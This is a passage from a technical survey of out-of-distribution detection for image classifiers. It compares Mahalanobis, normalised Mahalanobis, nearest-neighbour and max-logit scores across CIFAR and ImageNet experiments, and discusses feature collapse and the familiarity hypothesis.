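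The Mahalanobis distance on the teacher's own features had an FPR95 of 1.1% for other domains but 81.2% for held-out classes. These features easily separate digits from tissue samples, but they don't separate one type of tissue from another well enough. The group's 2025 paper uses both kinds of features in sequence. A nearest-neighbour test on DINOv2 features first rejects images from other domains, with a threshold that accepts 99% of the training images. A detector on the classifier's features then tests the rest. This keeps the two kinds of information separate, but it requires running two networks on every image.

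Neither approach reliably detects new classes within a familiar domain. Even with the teacher, catching 95% of images from the held-out classes means also flagging 59% of normal images.

### Whether collapse harms detection

Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Semantic Hegemony*, start from the same geometry but argue that collapse can make detection easier. Suppose that the scores of familiar inputs have standard deviation σ, and that the average score of novel inputs is higher by at least Δ. With a threshold halfway across the gap, Chebyshev's inequality limits the share of false alarms to 4σ²/Δ². If Δ is 0.1 and σ is 0.01, that is at most 4%, and it approaches zero as the familiar features collapse. (Limiting missed anomalies would also require an assumption about the spread of their scores.)

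The two theorems disagree because they make different assumptions about novel inputs. Peng and colleagues keep Δ fixed as the familiar features shrink together, while *Beyond the Class Subspace* assumes that novel inputs also deviate little in the suppressed directions. Either can happen, since the training loss includes no novel inputs.

Peng and colleagues tested their idea on a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100. The leading directions held about 490 times as much variance as all the others, so differences in the remaining directions barely affect an ordinary distance. Their method measures nearest-neighbour distance separately in the two sets of directions, rescales each score by its mean and standard deviation on normal data, and averages the two. For handwritten digits, this reduced FPR95 from 31.3% to 2.3%.

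They present the digits as anomalies that the detector missed because of collapse, but the largest logit had an FPR95 of only 0.01% on the same digits. The network's outputs already distinguished the digits, so only the distance scores had trouble with them. On house numbers, the largest logit did worst, with an FPR95 of 86.2%, compared with 42.1% for ordinary nearest-neighbour distance and 32.0% for the split version. Splitting the space also didn't help with every network. With a DenseNet, it raised FPR95 on the digits from 1.6% to 5.5%.

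If collapse is harmful, a loss that makes classes more compact should make detection worse. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) tested this with CenterLoss, a penalty that pulls each image's features towards its class centre. The detector used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and combined the Mahalanobis distance with two other scores. Adding CenterLoss raised classification accuracy from 93.1% to 93.4% but lowered the detector's average AUROC from 0.948 to 0.937.

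This is weak evidence. The comparison used one random seed, and over five seeds the version with CenterLoss had a standard deviation of 0.0085, not much less than the difference of 0.0117. The part of the detector that combines the scores had also trained on house numbers, one of the three kinds of OOD data in the test.

Supervised contrastive training, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space and pushes different classes apart, has larger but mixed effects. On CIFAR-10, Peng and colleagues found that it reduced the average FPR95 of the nearest-neighbour score from 30.3% to 10.9%. But on the eight single-domain data sets, the same kind of training raised FPR95 for images from other domains from 35.0% to 44.4%. The cause is uncertain because the networks and tests differ. One plausible explanation is that a network already needs varied features to tell frogs from trucks,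 but not to tell one tissue from another.

Some detectors rely on collapse. *BootOOD* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that collapsed class means all lie at the same distance from the centre. With ten classes, the point halfway between two means lies at exactly two-thirds of that distance. The method mixes the features of images from different classes and trains the network to place these mixtures closer to the centre than real images. The paper reports better detection on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class version of ImageNet than earlier methods that use no real outliers. But the method also adds a training objective, so the improvement can't be credited to collapse alone.

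Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite a more direct test by Harun and colleagues, who varied the amount of collapse and found that stronger collapse improved OOD detection but made the network generalise less well to OOD data. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's own benchmark indicates that the effect on detection depends on the score. Scores based on class means or decision boundaries became more competitive as collapse increased, while scores based on gradients or on the shape of the data did relatively better when collapse was weaker.

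They also used eight measurements of collapse to predict which detectors would suit a network, without using any OOD data for that network. They trained the predictor on one architecture and used it to shortlist detectors for another. The best detector on each shortlist came 55–80% closer to the best available detector than the strongest single detector did. This comparison favors the shortlists, because an operator would still have to identify the best detector on each one.

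### Lost information and unused information

For the dogs that landed among the cats, the encoder may have discarded whatever distinguishes them from cats, or it may have kept the difference in a form that the Mahalanobis distance doesn't detect. Both explanations are compatible with the AUROC of 0.537 and with the plot, which shows only two of the directions.

Garrepalli and colleagues introduced a way to tell these explanations apart by training an oracle detector, a classifier that learns from labelled examples of both known and novel classes, with the network's features as its only input. If the oracle does well on new images, the features contain enough information to detect those novel classes. If an anomaly score still does poorly, the problem must be in how the score uses that information.

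In their main experiments, they trained a ResNet-34 on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes or 80 of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes. The oracle was a random forest, which combines the votes of 1,000 decision trees. They also trained oracle representations, using networks that had seen every class, including those treated as novel, to estimate how well the architecture could do if it were able to learn the relevant features. A "hybrid" network had to reconstruct the image from its features as well as classify it, which discourages the encoder from discarding detail.

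The table gives the average AUROC. Local outlier factor is a nearest-neighbour method that compares a point's distance from its neighbours with those neighbours' distances from their own neighbours.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, classifier | CIFAR-10, hybrid | CIFAR-100, classifier | CIFAR-100, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local outlier factor | 0.443 | 0.443 | 0.441 | 0.413 |
| Largest logit | 0.776 | 0.787 | 0.717 | 0.724 |
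| Oracle detector | 0.905 | 0.983 | 0.789 | 0.825 |
| Oracle detector on oracle representation | 0.987 | 0.997 | 0.809 | 0.845 |

On the CIFAR-10 classifier's features, the nearest-neighbour method did worse than guessing, while the oracle reached 0.905, so the features held much information that the nearest-neighbour method didn't use. Some information was also missing, since training on all ten classes raised the oracle's result to 0.987. Reconstruction recovered most of that loss, but the largest logit's result rose only from 0.776 to 0.787, because keeping more information in the features helps little if the score doesn't use it.

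The nearest-neighbour method did better on features whose training involved distances. Garrepalli and colleagues also used a triplet loss, which requires an image to lie closer to another of its own class than to one of a different class. On those features, the AUROC of local outlier factor rose to 0.660, still below that of the largest logit on ordinary features.

CIFAR-100 was harder than CIFAR-10 even for an oracle, perhaps partly because a novel class is more likely to share features with a known class when there are more known classes. The networks were weak classifiers, with accuracy of about 56% on CIFAR-100 and 86% on CIFAR-10, so stronger networks might retain more information.

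Unlike a real detector, an oracle trains on examples of the same novel classes that appear in its test. It can learn what birds look like in feature space, for example, and then search for them. The performance gap between an oracle and an ordinary score therefore reflects both information that a better general-purpose score could use and information that helps only if the novel classes are known in advance.

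### Irrelevant features

Li and colleagues used oracles to divide the error of the Mahalanobis distance into parts. They tested two ResNets and two vision transformers (ViTs, which process an image as a sequence of patches), all trained on ImageNet. For OOD data, they used iNaturalist, a collection of textures, and ImageNet-OOD, which contains photographs of objects outside the thousand ImageNet classes.

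Their oracle was linear, so it scored each image by a weighted sum of its features. They attribute the oracle's remaining error (one minus its AUROC) to indistinguishable features, meaning that the network produces similar features for normal and OOD images.

To estimate the error due to irrelevant features, they computed the principal components of the normal and OOD features together, which are perpendicular directions in order of decreasing variance. They kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever gave the Mahalanobis distance the highest AUROC. Their estimate was the improvement in AUROC over using all the features. If the AUROC were 0.75 with all features, 0.87 with the selected components and 0.92 for the oracle, irrelevant features would account for 0.12 of the error and indistinguishable ones for 0.08, with 0.05 left over.

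Selecting components raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two ViTs, it closed nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis distance and the oracle. The features contained the information needed to separate normal from OOD images, but the distance also included many directions irrelevant to that difference.

This selection is not a practical detector because it requires OOD data, and the best choice of components depends on which OOD data are used. For one of the ViTs, the 32 components that helped detect ImageNet-OOD made detection of textures and iNaturalist images significantly worse, so a direction that is irrelevant to one kind of anomaly may still be needed to detect another. Refinements of the Mahalanobis distance that try to down-weight irrelevant directions using only normal data barely improved detection with the ViTs, if at all.

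### What a linear oracle can establish

A simple detector can beat a linear oracle, so the oracle's remaining error does not show what any detector could achieve. Li and colleagues therefore go too far in calling that error irreducible and concluding that no method based on these features could detect the images in question. Suppose that normal inputs lie on a circle of radius 1 in a two-dimensional feature space and OOD inputs lie on a circle of radius 2 with the same centre. Any weighted sum of the two features has an AUROC of 0.5, because both circles are symmetric about the centre. Distance from the centre separates them perfectly, and so does the Mahalanobis distance.

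No detector using features from a given layer can exceed the AUROC of the exact density ratio between normal and OOD features. An oracle trained on examples can only approach that limit. If it scores high on new images, the features contain information that separates normal from OOD inputs, but a low score may only mean that the oracle was too simple or had too few examples. The random forest of Garrepalli and colleagues can detect nonlinear differences, including the two circles, but it can still miss some. Li and colleagues found that the linear oracle's error persisted even in a much larger pretrained model, so a real loss of information is plausible but not proven.

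Even a perfect oracle's result would apply only to the layer it examined. Earlier layers may still contain information missing from the penultimate layer, because they have not yet reduced the image to what is needed for the output. Ray's detector therefore uses an earlier layer to capture texture and colour. Of the four versions Ray compared, the one without the earlier layer had the lowest average AUROC, at 0.927, though this result also comes from a single random seed.

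## Fitting Gaussians and nearest neighbours to learned features

An anomaly score can fail because it assumes the wrong shape for the normal data, even when the features contain the information needed to detect the anomaly. The Mahalanobis detector models each class as a Gaussian. Nearest-neighbour scoring does not assume a particular shape, but it depends more on how the features are scaled.

### The Mahalanobis detector

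Kimin Lee and colleagues introduced the standard version in 2018. It uses a trained classifier and its labelled training images:

1. Compute the features of every training image, and average them within each class c to get the class mean μ_c.
2. Subtract from each feature vector the mean of its own class, and compute a single covariance matrix Σ from all these deviations.
3. For a new image with features z, compute the squared distance to every class mean, d_c²(z) = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c). The smallest of these is the anomaly score.
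4. Choose the threshold that accepts 95% of normal images, and flag any image with a higher score.

The method assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, and that all classes have the same covariance.

Lee and colleagues based these assumptions on the form of the classifier. Under them, the log density of class c is −½d_c²(z) plus a constant, and

−½d_c²(z) = −½zᵀΣ⁻¹z + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹z − ½μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c

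The first term on the right is the same for every class, so it cancels when Bayes' theorem turns the densities into class probabilities. This leaves a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, which is the form of a logit. Gaussian classes with equal covariance therefore lead to a softmax classifier, but many other feature distributions are compatible with the same classifier. The cancelled term matters for anomaly detection because it grows with the size of z. Since it has no effect on the class probabilities, a classifier's accuracy is no evidence that this part of the distance is right.

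Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, call the assumption of equal covariance across classes implausible. A logit depends heavily on the direction of the feature vector, so each class tends to stretch out from the origin in its own direction. A shared covariance gives every class an ellipsoid with the same shape and orientation, which cannot fit classes that stretch in different directions.

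Lee and colleagues also computed the score at every layer and combined the results with logistic regression. For a CIFAR-10 network tested on house numbers, Kamoi and Kobayashi found that this raised the AUROC from 0.939 to 0.984. But logistic regression needs examples of anomalies, and the benefit may not extend to other kinds. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the AUROC for small ImageNet photographs was 0.974, but only 0.719 when the detector was fitted without examples of them. *TrustMix* (2026) avoids the regression by averaging the distance over several layers, and reports that in deeper networks this gives a better signal than the last layer alone. Most later work uses only the penultimate layer.

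### Testing the two assumptions

In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) investigated why the Mahalanobis detector works for some networks but not for others of similar accuracy. SwinV2-B, a vision transformer, classifies ImageNet photographs with 87.1% accuracy, and one ViT reaches 84.5%. On NINCO, a set of photographs that people have filtered to exclude ImageNet classes, the detector had an FPR95 of 58.2% with SwinV2-B but only 31.3% with the less accurate ViT.

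Their first test concerned the norm, or length, of the feature vectors. If the features of a class follow a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, the squared norm has mean

tr(Σ) + ‖μ‖²

where tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances. As with a standard Gaussian, the norm in many dimensions usually stays close to the square root of this value. For example, with 1,024 independent features that each have mean 1 and variance 1, the norm is about 45.3, give or take 0.9. Müller and Hein drew samples from the Gaussians fitted to SwinV2-B, and the norms in each class varied little, as expected. The norms of the real features varied far more, both within and between classes, and had heavy tails, which means that extreme values were much more common than in a Gaussian.

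They also used quantile plots to compare the features, after subtracting the class means, with a standard Gaussian along three directions. In a standard Gaussian, one value in a thousand exceeds 3.09. If one in a thousand exceeds 5 instead, the plot bends away from the diagonal. The plots for SwinV2-B and another transformer, DeiT3, showed such heavy tails, while the ViT's plot stayed close to the diagonal.

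To test the assumption of equal covariance, they computed a deviation score. For a class with covariance Σᵢ, let

A = Σ^(−1/2) (Σᵢ − Σ) Σ^(−1/2)

For a unit vector u, uᵀAu is the relative difference between the class's variance and the shared variance along u in the whitened features. The score is the average of (uᵀAu)² over all directions and classes. If every class had either 1.5 or 0.5 times the shared variance in every direction, the score would be 0.25. SwinV2-B scored 0.26 and DeiT3 scored 0.24, but the ViT scored only 0.05.

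It is hard to fix this by giving each class its own covariance, because a covariance matrix for 1,024 features has 524,800 separate entries and ImageNet has only about 1,300 training images per class. Müller and Hein note that attempts to fit more flexible Gaussian mixtures to the features of existing ImageNet classifiers had not succeeded.

More flexibility can also harm detection. Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, scored ImageNet features by their closeness to a few training images from each class. The AUROC was 0.732 when each class had its own distance scale and 0.871 when all classes shared one. This is probably because almost any input, including a novel one, counts as close to a class with a wide scale. Assuming equal covariance can therefore help detection even when the classes' covariances differ.

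### Why inputs with small norms escape

The norms strongly affect the score. With SwinV2-B, images with large norms got high anomaly scores and images with small norms got low ones, whether or not they were normal. Müller and Hein confirmed this by multiplying the features of the NINCO images by a constant while leaving the normal images unchanged. The detector flagged every NINCO image as anomalous when they doubled the features, and accepted every one as normal when they halved the features or set them to zero.

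As a simplified example, suppose there are 1,000 features, each with variance 1 within every class, and each class mean lies 20 units from the origin. The squared distance from a normal image to its own class mean averages 1,000, give or take 45, and the squared norm of its features averages 1,000 + 20² = 1,400. A novel image with the same squared norm, but with features at right angles to every class mean, has a squared distance of 1,400 + 400 = 1,800 to each mean, so the detector flags it. If its features were half as long, the squared distance would be 350 + 400 = 750, and at the origin it would be only 400. Both distances are smaller than those of almost any normal image, so the detector would score the novel image as very normal in either case.

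This resembles the earlier problem with the centre of a high-dimensional Gaussian, where the density is highest but samples almost never land. The detector flags unusually large distances but not unusually small ones.

Images of a single colour often produce small norms because they activate few features. Müller and Hein tested detectors on 17 kinds of simple synthetic image and counted a failure when FPR95 was at least 10%. The Mahalanobis detector failed on 10 of the 17 with SwinV2-B and on 14 with a ViT based on CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions.

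### Dividing by the norm

Müller and Hein's remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its norm before computing the class means, the covariance and the distances:

ẑ = z / ‖z‖

All the features then lie on a sphere of radius 1, so a novel input can no longer look normal just because its features are small. The Gaussian model also fits better. The deviation score fell from 0.26 to 0.12 for SwinV2-B, and the quantile plots moved closer to the diagonal. False alarms became more evenly spread across classes. The 5% of normal test images that the detector flagged came from 634 of the 1,000 classes before normalisation and 728 afterwards. If 2,500 false alarms fell on classes at random, they would reach about 920 classes, fewer than the 1,000 that Müller and Hein take as the ideal.

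Normalisation reduced SwinV2-B's FPR95 on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%. Across 44 ImageNet models and five OOD data sets, it reduced the average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%, with 41 of the models improving on average. It also eliminated the failures on synthetic images for the three models in that comparison.

The method does this by discarding the norm, which can itself be evidence of novelty. If a novel image's features point in the same direction as those of a normal image but are half as long, normalisation makes the two identical, and no later score can separate them. Two of the three models that got worse were ViTs trained with the same recipe as the ViT above, whose norms already roughly matched what would be expected under a Gaussian. For that ViT, FPR95 on NINCO rose from 31.3% to 35.7%.

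For the third model, a ResNet-50, whether the norm helped depended on the type of anomaly. On near OOD data (NINCO and SSB-hard, another set of photographs of similar objects), normalisation reduced FPR95 from 75.5% to 65.4%. On far OOD data (textures, iNaturalist and OpenImage-O, a broad set of photographs), it raised FPR95 from 32.2% to 43.0%.

After normalisation, the Mahalanobis distance can also change when the features are multiplied by an invertible matrix, which it could not do before. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have norm 5. Multiplying the first feature by ten turns them into (30, 4) and (40, 3), whose norms are about 30 and 40. Normalisation now shrinks the second vector more than the first, and the covariance matrix cannot undo that, so the score again depends on the arbitrary scales of the features.

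Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, propose a partial version:

φ_β(z) = z / ‖z‖^β

With β = 0 the features do not change, and with β = 1 they all have norm 1. With β = 0.5, norms of 4 and 16 become 2 and 4, so some of the difference remains. β is chosen from the geometry of the normal features alone, and this typically works better than full normalisation. But normal data cannot be used to tell whether future anomalies will differ in norm. For the ResNet-50 above, full normalisation worked better on one group of OOD data, and no normalisation worked better on the other.

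### Which directions do the detecting

Kamoi and Kobayashi investigated why the original method worked despite its doubtful assumptions, using a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers. They split its 512 features into principal components, and the first nine held about 70% of the variance around the class means. They then used a similar split, without subtracting the means, to find where the class information was. A classifier using only the first nine of these components had an accuracy of 94.1%, the same as with all 512. With only the other 503, accuracy was 20.5%.

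The pattern reversed for detection. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.939 with all components, 0.941 with only the last 503 and 0.881 with only the first nine. Euclidean distance, which gives little weight to low-variance directions, scored 0.893. A single Gaussian fitted to all the images without class labels scored 0.939, the same as one Gaussian per class. For house numbers, the method therefore relied mainly on directions that the classifier hardly used, and it could succeed even if the Gaussians described the classes badly.

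The relative Mahalanobis distance, which Jie Ren and colleagues proposed in 2021 for near OOD data, works in nearly the opposite way. It subtracts the distance under a single Gaussian from the distance to the nearest class:

s(z) = min_c d_c²(z) − d₀²(z)

Here d₀² uses the mean and covariance of all the training features together. The score is a density ratio, because

log( p(z | c) / p₀(z) ) = ½(d₀²(z) − d_c²(z)) + constant

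where p₀ is the density of the single Gaussian. A low ratio means that the input looks no more like a particular class than like the training data in general. The reference density here comes from normal images, not from anomalies, so the ratio is optimal only if anomalies happen to resemble a blurred version of the training data. The general argument that density ratios do not depend on coordinates also has limited force. If the features change in a nonlinear way, the Gaussians refitted to them are not transformed versions of the old ones.

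The subtraction removes any direction that doesn't separate the classes. Suppose we rescale the features so that the variance within classes is 1 in every direction. In a direction where all the class means coincide, the total variance is also 1, so a deviation adds the same amount to both distances and cancels. With C classes, the means can differ in at most C − 1 independent directions. For ImageNet this limit is 999, so the subtraction removes at least 1,049 of the ResNet-50's 2,048 directions, but may remove as few as 25 of the 1,024 in SwinV2-B.

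This may explain Müller and Hein's results. With the ResNet-50, the relative distance reduced FPR95 for near OOD data from 75.5% to 64.6% but raised it for far OOD data from 32.2% to 61.2%. With SwinV2-B, it reduced FPR95 for both. Directions that do not separate the classes seem to add noise when the anomaly is a similar object, but they help detect very different images, as they did with the house numbers.

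Li and colleagues reduced the weight of low-variance directions. They modelled the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50 with one Gaussian per class, then moved the covariance step by step towards the identity matrix, which has variance 1 in every direction. The model fitted normal images less and less well, but its detection of OOD images improved at every step. Adding a constant to every variance, as engineers often do, also reduces the weight of low-variance directions. Reducing it helped here, whereas in Kamoi and Kobayashi's experiment those directions provided most of the evidence.

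The experiment also limits what one can conclude from the better Gaussian fit after normalisation. Müller and Hein improved the fit by changing the features, and detection usually improved too, but detection also improved when Li and colleagues left the features unchanged and made the fit worse. The fit to normal data was a poor guide to detection, as it was for the flows trained on celebrity photographs.

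### Nearest neighbours

In 2022, Yiyou Sun and colleagues proposed scoring an image by the distance from its feature vector to the k-th nearest training feature vector, after dividing each vector by its norm. This score is rₖ from the iris example, computed on learned features. The method does not assume that classes are Gaussian or have equal covariance, so a class can form a ring or several separate clusters. But without a covariance matrix, it does not correct for arbitrary differences in scale between features.

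Distances also tend to become alike in many dimensions. Kevin Beyer and colleagues proved in 1999 that if the spread of the distances shrinks relative to their average as variables are added, the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest approaches 1. For example, if 50,000 training points have 1,024 independent standard Gaussian features, the nearest is about 42 units from a typical new point and the farthest is about 49.

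Detection is still possible, because a detector compares the distances of different inputs, and a small difference can be reliable. In this example, the squared distance to the nearest neighbour varies by about 45 from one normal input to another. A single feature five standard deviations from its mean adds only about 25, which is hard to notice. But if every feature is off by half a standard deviation, together they add about 256, which stands out clearly. Concentration therefore makes novelty in a few features much harder to detect than novelty spread over many.

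Real features are rarely independent, and their intrinsic dimension can be much lower than the number of features, in which case Euclidean distances concentrate less. If 1,024 features vary equally in only ten directions, the standard deviation of the distances between points is about 23% of their average, compared with 2% if the features vary equally in all 1,024 directions.

However, features can vary in few directions because training has suppressed the others, along with any evidence of novelty they carried. For instance, nearest-neighbour distance did badly on held-out classes in the single-domain experiments of Yang, Kar and colleagues, even though most of the networks' features varied in few directions.

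Low intrinsic dimension does not help the Mahalanobis distance in this way, because the distance rescales every direction to variance 1, however little the data vary in it. The squared distances of training images to their own class means therefore average exactly the number of features whenever Σ is invertible. Intrinsic dimension may still matter in another way. In a study of many pretrained models, Janiak and colleagues found that the success of Mahalanobis detectors consistently correlated with the local intrinsic dimension of the normal features and with how their variance is distributed within classes. This correlation does not establish that changing either property would improve detection.

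### Which score suits which training

The table gives FPR95 for five of Müller and Hein's ImageNet models, with near OOD data before the slash and far OOD data after it. The two ViTs started from the same pretrained model and differ only in the final stage of training, which used different learning rates and image augmentations. "Contrastive" means supervised contrastive training.

| Network | Mahalanobis | Normalised Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour |
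|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 69.8 / 22.7 | 46.7 / 13.3 | 61.1 / 20.8 | 69.8 / 20.2 |
| ViT-B, first version | 44.6 / 13.0 | 49.0 / 14.5 | 48.3 / 19.1 | 74.9 / 40.6 |
| ViT-B, second version | 77.4 / 38.7 | 56.8 / 25.8 | 68.1 / 33.0 | 73.4 / 30.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.5 / 32.2 | 65.4 / 43.0 | 64.6 / 61.2 | 88.3 / 54.2 |
| ResNet-50, contrastive | 98.2 / 93.7 | 71.3 / 26.6 | 91.3 / 89.5 | 77.3 / 26.8 |

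The second ViT is slightly more accurate than the first, at 85.1% against 84.5%, but the Mahalanobis distance works far worse on it. Nearest-neighbour distance works better on the second ViT, so a change in the last stage of training was enough to take it from much worse than the Mahalanobis distance to better.

Contrastive training makes the plain Mahalanobis distance almost useless, while the two scores that normalise the features work about equally well on far OOD data. This may be because the contrastive loss compares only the directions of vectors, so it does little to keep their norms regular.

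Nearest-neighbour distance did better on a smaller problem. In *MahaVar*'s comparison on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it had an AUROC of 0.918, compared with 0.908 for normalised Mahalanobis distance and 0.881 for the plain version. Normalised Mahalanobis did best on CIFAR-100, with 0.828, compared with 0.784 for nearest neighbours and 0.669 for plain Mahalanobis. It also did best on ImageNet, where it averaged 0.878 over three networks, compared with 0.834 for nearest neighbours and 0.802 for plain Mahalanobis. Plain Mahalanobis also did poorly in Dietterich and Guyer's experiments, which the next section covers.

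*MahaVar* adds a term to the score, the variance of an image's distances to all the class means. A normal image tends to be close to one mean and far from the rest, while an OOD image is often at a similar distance from all of them. With four classes, distances of 2, 10, 10 and 10 have a variance of 12, whereas 7, 9, 10 and 10 have a variance of 1.5. On ImageNet, this term raised the average AUROC from 0.878 to 0.886, although the variance alone scored only 0.599. The term's weight was chosen using a validation set of photographs from OpenImage-O, which also supplied one of the five test sets, so part of the gain may not carry over to unfamiliar kinds of anomaly.

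Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores on smaller data sets, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Normalised Mahalanobis beat the plain version in 93% of cases with VGG-13, a convolutional network, and in 61% with ViTs. However, it was rarely among the best scores overall. On the convolutional networks, the best scores were logit-based for near OOD data and based on class directions or distances to decision boundaries for far OOD data. On the ViTs, the best scores for more distant OOD data often measured how much of a feature vector lies outside the main directions of the normal data.

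They also tried removing directions of low variance before computing each score. This improved the Mahalanobis distance in 50 of 64 comparisons on convolutional networks, which agrees with Li and colleagues' ResNet-50 experiment. In a separate test on ImageNet models, normalised Mahalanobis was the best score most often, but in only 34% of cases, while the plain version was best in 6%.

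## Scores that measure missing familiar features

Two simple anomaly scores use only a classifier's outputs, not distances between features, yet they often perform as well as more elaborate detectors. One explanation is that they respond to the absence of familiar features in an image, not to anything new in it.

### Maximum softmax probability and max logit

Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability as a baseline detector in 2016. It is the probability that the classifier gives to its preferred class, and a low value signals novelty. Max logit uses the largest raw score instead:

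maxₖ ℓₖ = maxₖ wₖᵀz

The largest softmax probability and the max logit can disagree because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 give a largest probability of 0.84, and so do logits of 14, 12 and 11, although the max logit rises from 4 to 14. Softmax also saturates, so the largest probability can stay close to 1 even when the logits change a lot. If an image's features double in length, its logits might go from 20, 10 and 5 to 40, 20 and 10, but the largest probability is above 0.9999 in both cases.

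Neither score depends on the arbitrary scales of the features, because the logits do not. But max logit is ambiguous in another way, because adding the same vector v to every class's weights adds vᵀz to every logit. This leaves the probabilities and the training loss unchanged, but it can change which of two images has the larger max logit. Penalising large weights removes this ambiguity, since the penalty is smallest when each feature's weights average zero across the classes. Dietterich and Guyer found that the weights in their networks were almost exactly centred in this way.

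In *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) propose scoring images by the gap between the largest logit and the average of the others. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves this gap unchanged. With centred weights, the K logits add up to zero, so the others average −1/(K − 1) times the largest. The gap is then K/(K − 1) times the max logit and ranks images exactly as the max logit does. In such a network, any benefit over max logit must come from a refinement that averages only the highest few of the remaining logits. Their main experiments use CLIP, whose logits need not add up to zero. They also report that on CLIP, the softmax score generally separates familiar from novel images better than max logit does.

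### A good classifier as a detector

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, asked whether specialised detectors of novel categories were any better than a well-trained classifier. They trained a small convolutional network for longer than usual, with stronger image augmentation and with label smoothing, which makes the target probabilities slightly less extreme. They then compared it with two leading methods:

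- ARPL+CS learns a point for each class that represents everything outside the class, and also trains on generated images that resemble no class.
- OpenHybrid trains a normalizing flow on the classifier's features and uses its density as the score.

The table gives the AUROC for detecting held-out classes. The networks were trained on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and on 20 of the 200 in Tiny ImageNet.

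| Detector | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, earlier published result | 0.677 | 0.886 | 0.577 |
| Softmax, better training | 0.901 | 0.960 | 0.827 |
| Max logit, better training | 0.936 | 0.971 | 0.830 |
| ARPL+CS, published result | 0.910 | 0.967 | 0.782 |
| ARPL+CS, better training | 0.939 | 0.968 | 0.825 |
| OpenHybrid, published result | 0.950 | 0.947 | 0.793 |

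Most of the improvement came from training the classifier better, and a smaller part came from replacing softmax with max logit. With equally good training, ARPL+CS and max logit differed by only 0.0003 on average over six data sets. OpenHybrid still had the best result on CIFAR-10, although Vaze and colleagues could not reproduce that result with their shorter training.

Max logit also works for OOD detection. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) reports that, for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, max logit had an average AUROC of 0.944 over six OOD data sets, compared with 0.934 for the softmax score.

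Across the small data sets, a classifier's accuracy and its AUROC for novel classes had a correlation of 0.95. Vaze and colleagues then tested ImageNet classifiers on two sets of a thousand novel classes. The "easy" set was far from the known classes in ImageNet's hierarchy of concepts, and the "hard" set was close to them. The correlation was 0.63 for the easy set and 0.88 for the hard set. Li and colleagues found a similar trend in 54 models, but above about 75% accuracy the AUROC varied more and depended heavily on the pretraining data.

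Vaze and colleagues explain the correlation through calibration. A calibrated classifier is right, for example, on 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence. With unlimited data, the usual training loss produces a calibrated classifier, so they expect more accurate classifiers to be better calibrated, which would make low confidence a better sign of a new class. But calibration is an average over images of known classes, so it does not guarantee low confidence on novel inputs, such as the dogs that Li and colleagues' small network confidently labelled as trucks.

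### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer's alternative explanation, the familiarity hypothesis, is that these scores succeed mainly by detecting the absence of familiar features, not the presence of novel ones.

Suppose an ordinary dog activates five features at a strength of 2, and each feature has a weight of 0.5 for the class "dog", so the logit is 5. An unfamiliar animal that activates only three of these features, at the same strength, gets a logit of 3. If it also has a trunk, and no feature responds to trunks, the trunk has no effect on the score. The animal looks novel only because two dog features are missing.

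To look for this pattern, Dietterich and Guyer trained a DenseNet on six CIFAR-10 classes and counted the features with activations above 1. Images of known classes had about 10 such features on average, and images of the four novel classes had about 6. The difference persisted at all but the lowest thresholds. A plot of the features showed that training had pulled the known classes outwards into six clusters, while the novel images mostly stayed near the centre. This could help explain why methods that search for outliers do badly, since the novel images lie between the clusters instead of beyond them.

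*All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) reports results that fit the hypothesis. For example, unfamiliar photographs were easier to detect after cropping, which disrupts their overall structure, than after resizing, which preserves it.

### Blurring the object

Counting active features does not show whether the missing ones describe the object or its background. To find out, Dietterich and Guyer used PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with marked object outlines. They trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, with extra training images from ImageNet, and treated seven other kinds as novel. For each test photograph, they made a copy with the object strongly blurred and the background intact.

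If z_j is the activation of feature j in the original and z̃_j its activation in the copy, the on-object score for class k is

OO(j, k) = average of (z_j − z̃_j) over images of class k

A score above 0.02 marks a presence feature, which is more active when the object is visible. A score below −0.02 marks an absence feature, which becomes more active when the object disappears. Combining this with the sign of the feature's weight gives four types:

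| Effect of blurring | Positive weight for the class | Negative weight for the class |
|---|---|---|
| Activation falls | positive presence | negative presence |
| Activation rises | positive absence | negative absence |

Blurring lowers the logit through the positive presence and negative absence features, and raises it through the other two types. Under the hypothesis, a novel object will act like a blur, so the positive presence and negative absence features should account for most of the drop in max logit.

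Dietterich and Guyer compared each feature's contribution to the logit, w_jk z_j, with its average over known images of the same class. In the novel image with the lowest max logit, positive presence features lowered the logit by 6.23 and negative absence features by 1.11. Negative presence features lowered it by only 0.13 and positive absence features by 0.05. Over all 857 novel images, positive presence features accounted for nearly all the variation in the score. In the novel images that looked least novel, these features were more active than in the average known image.

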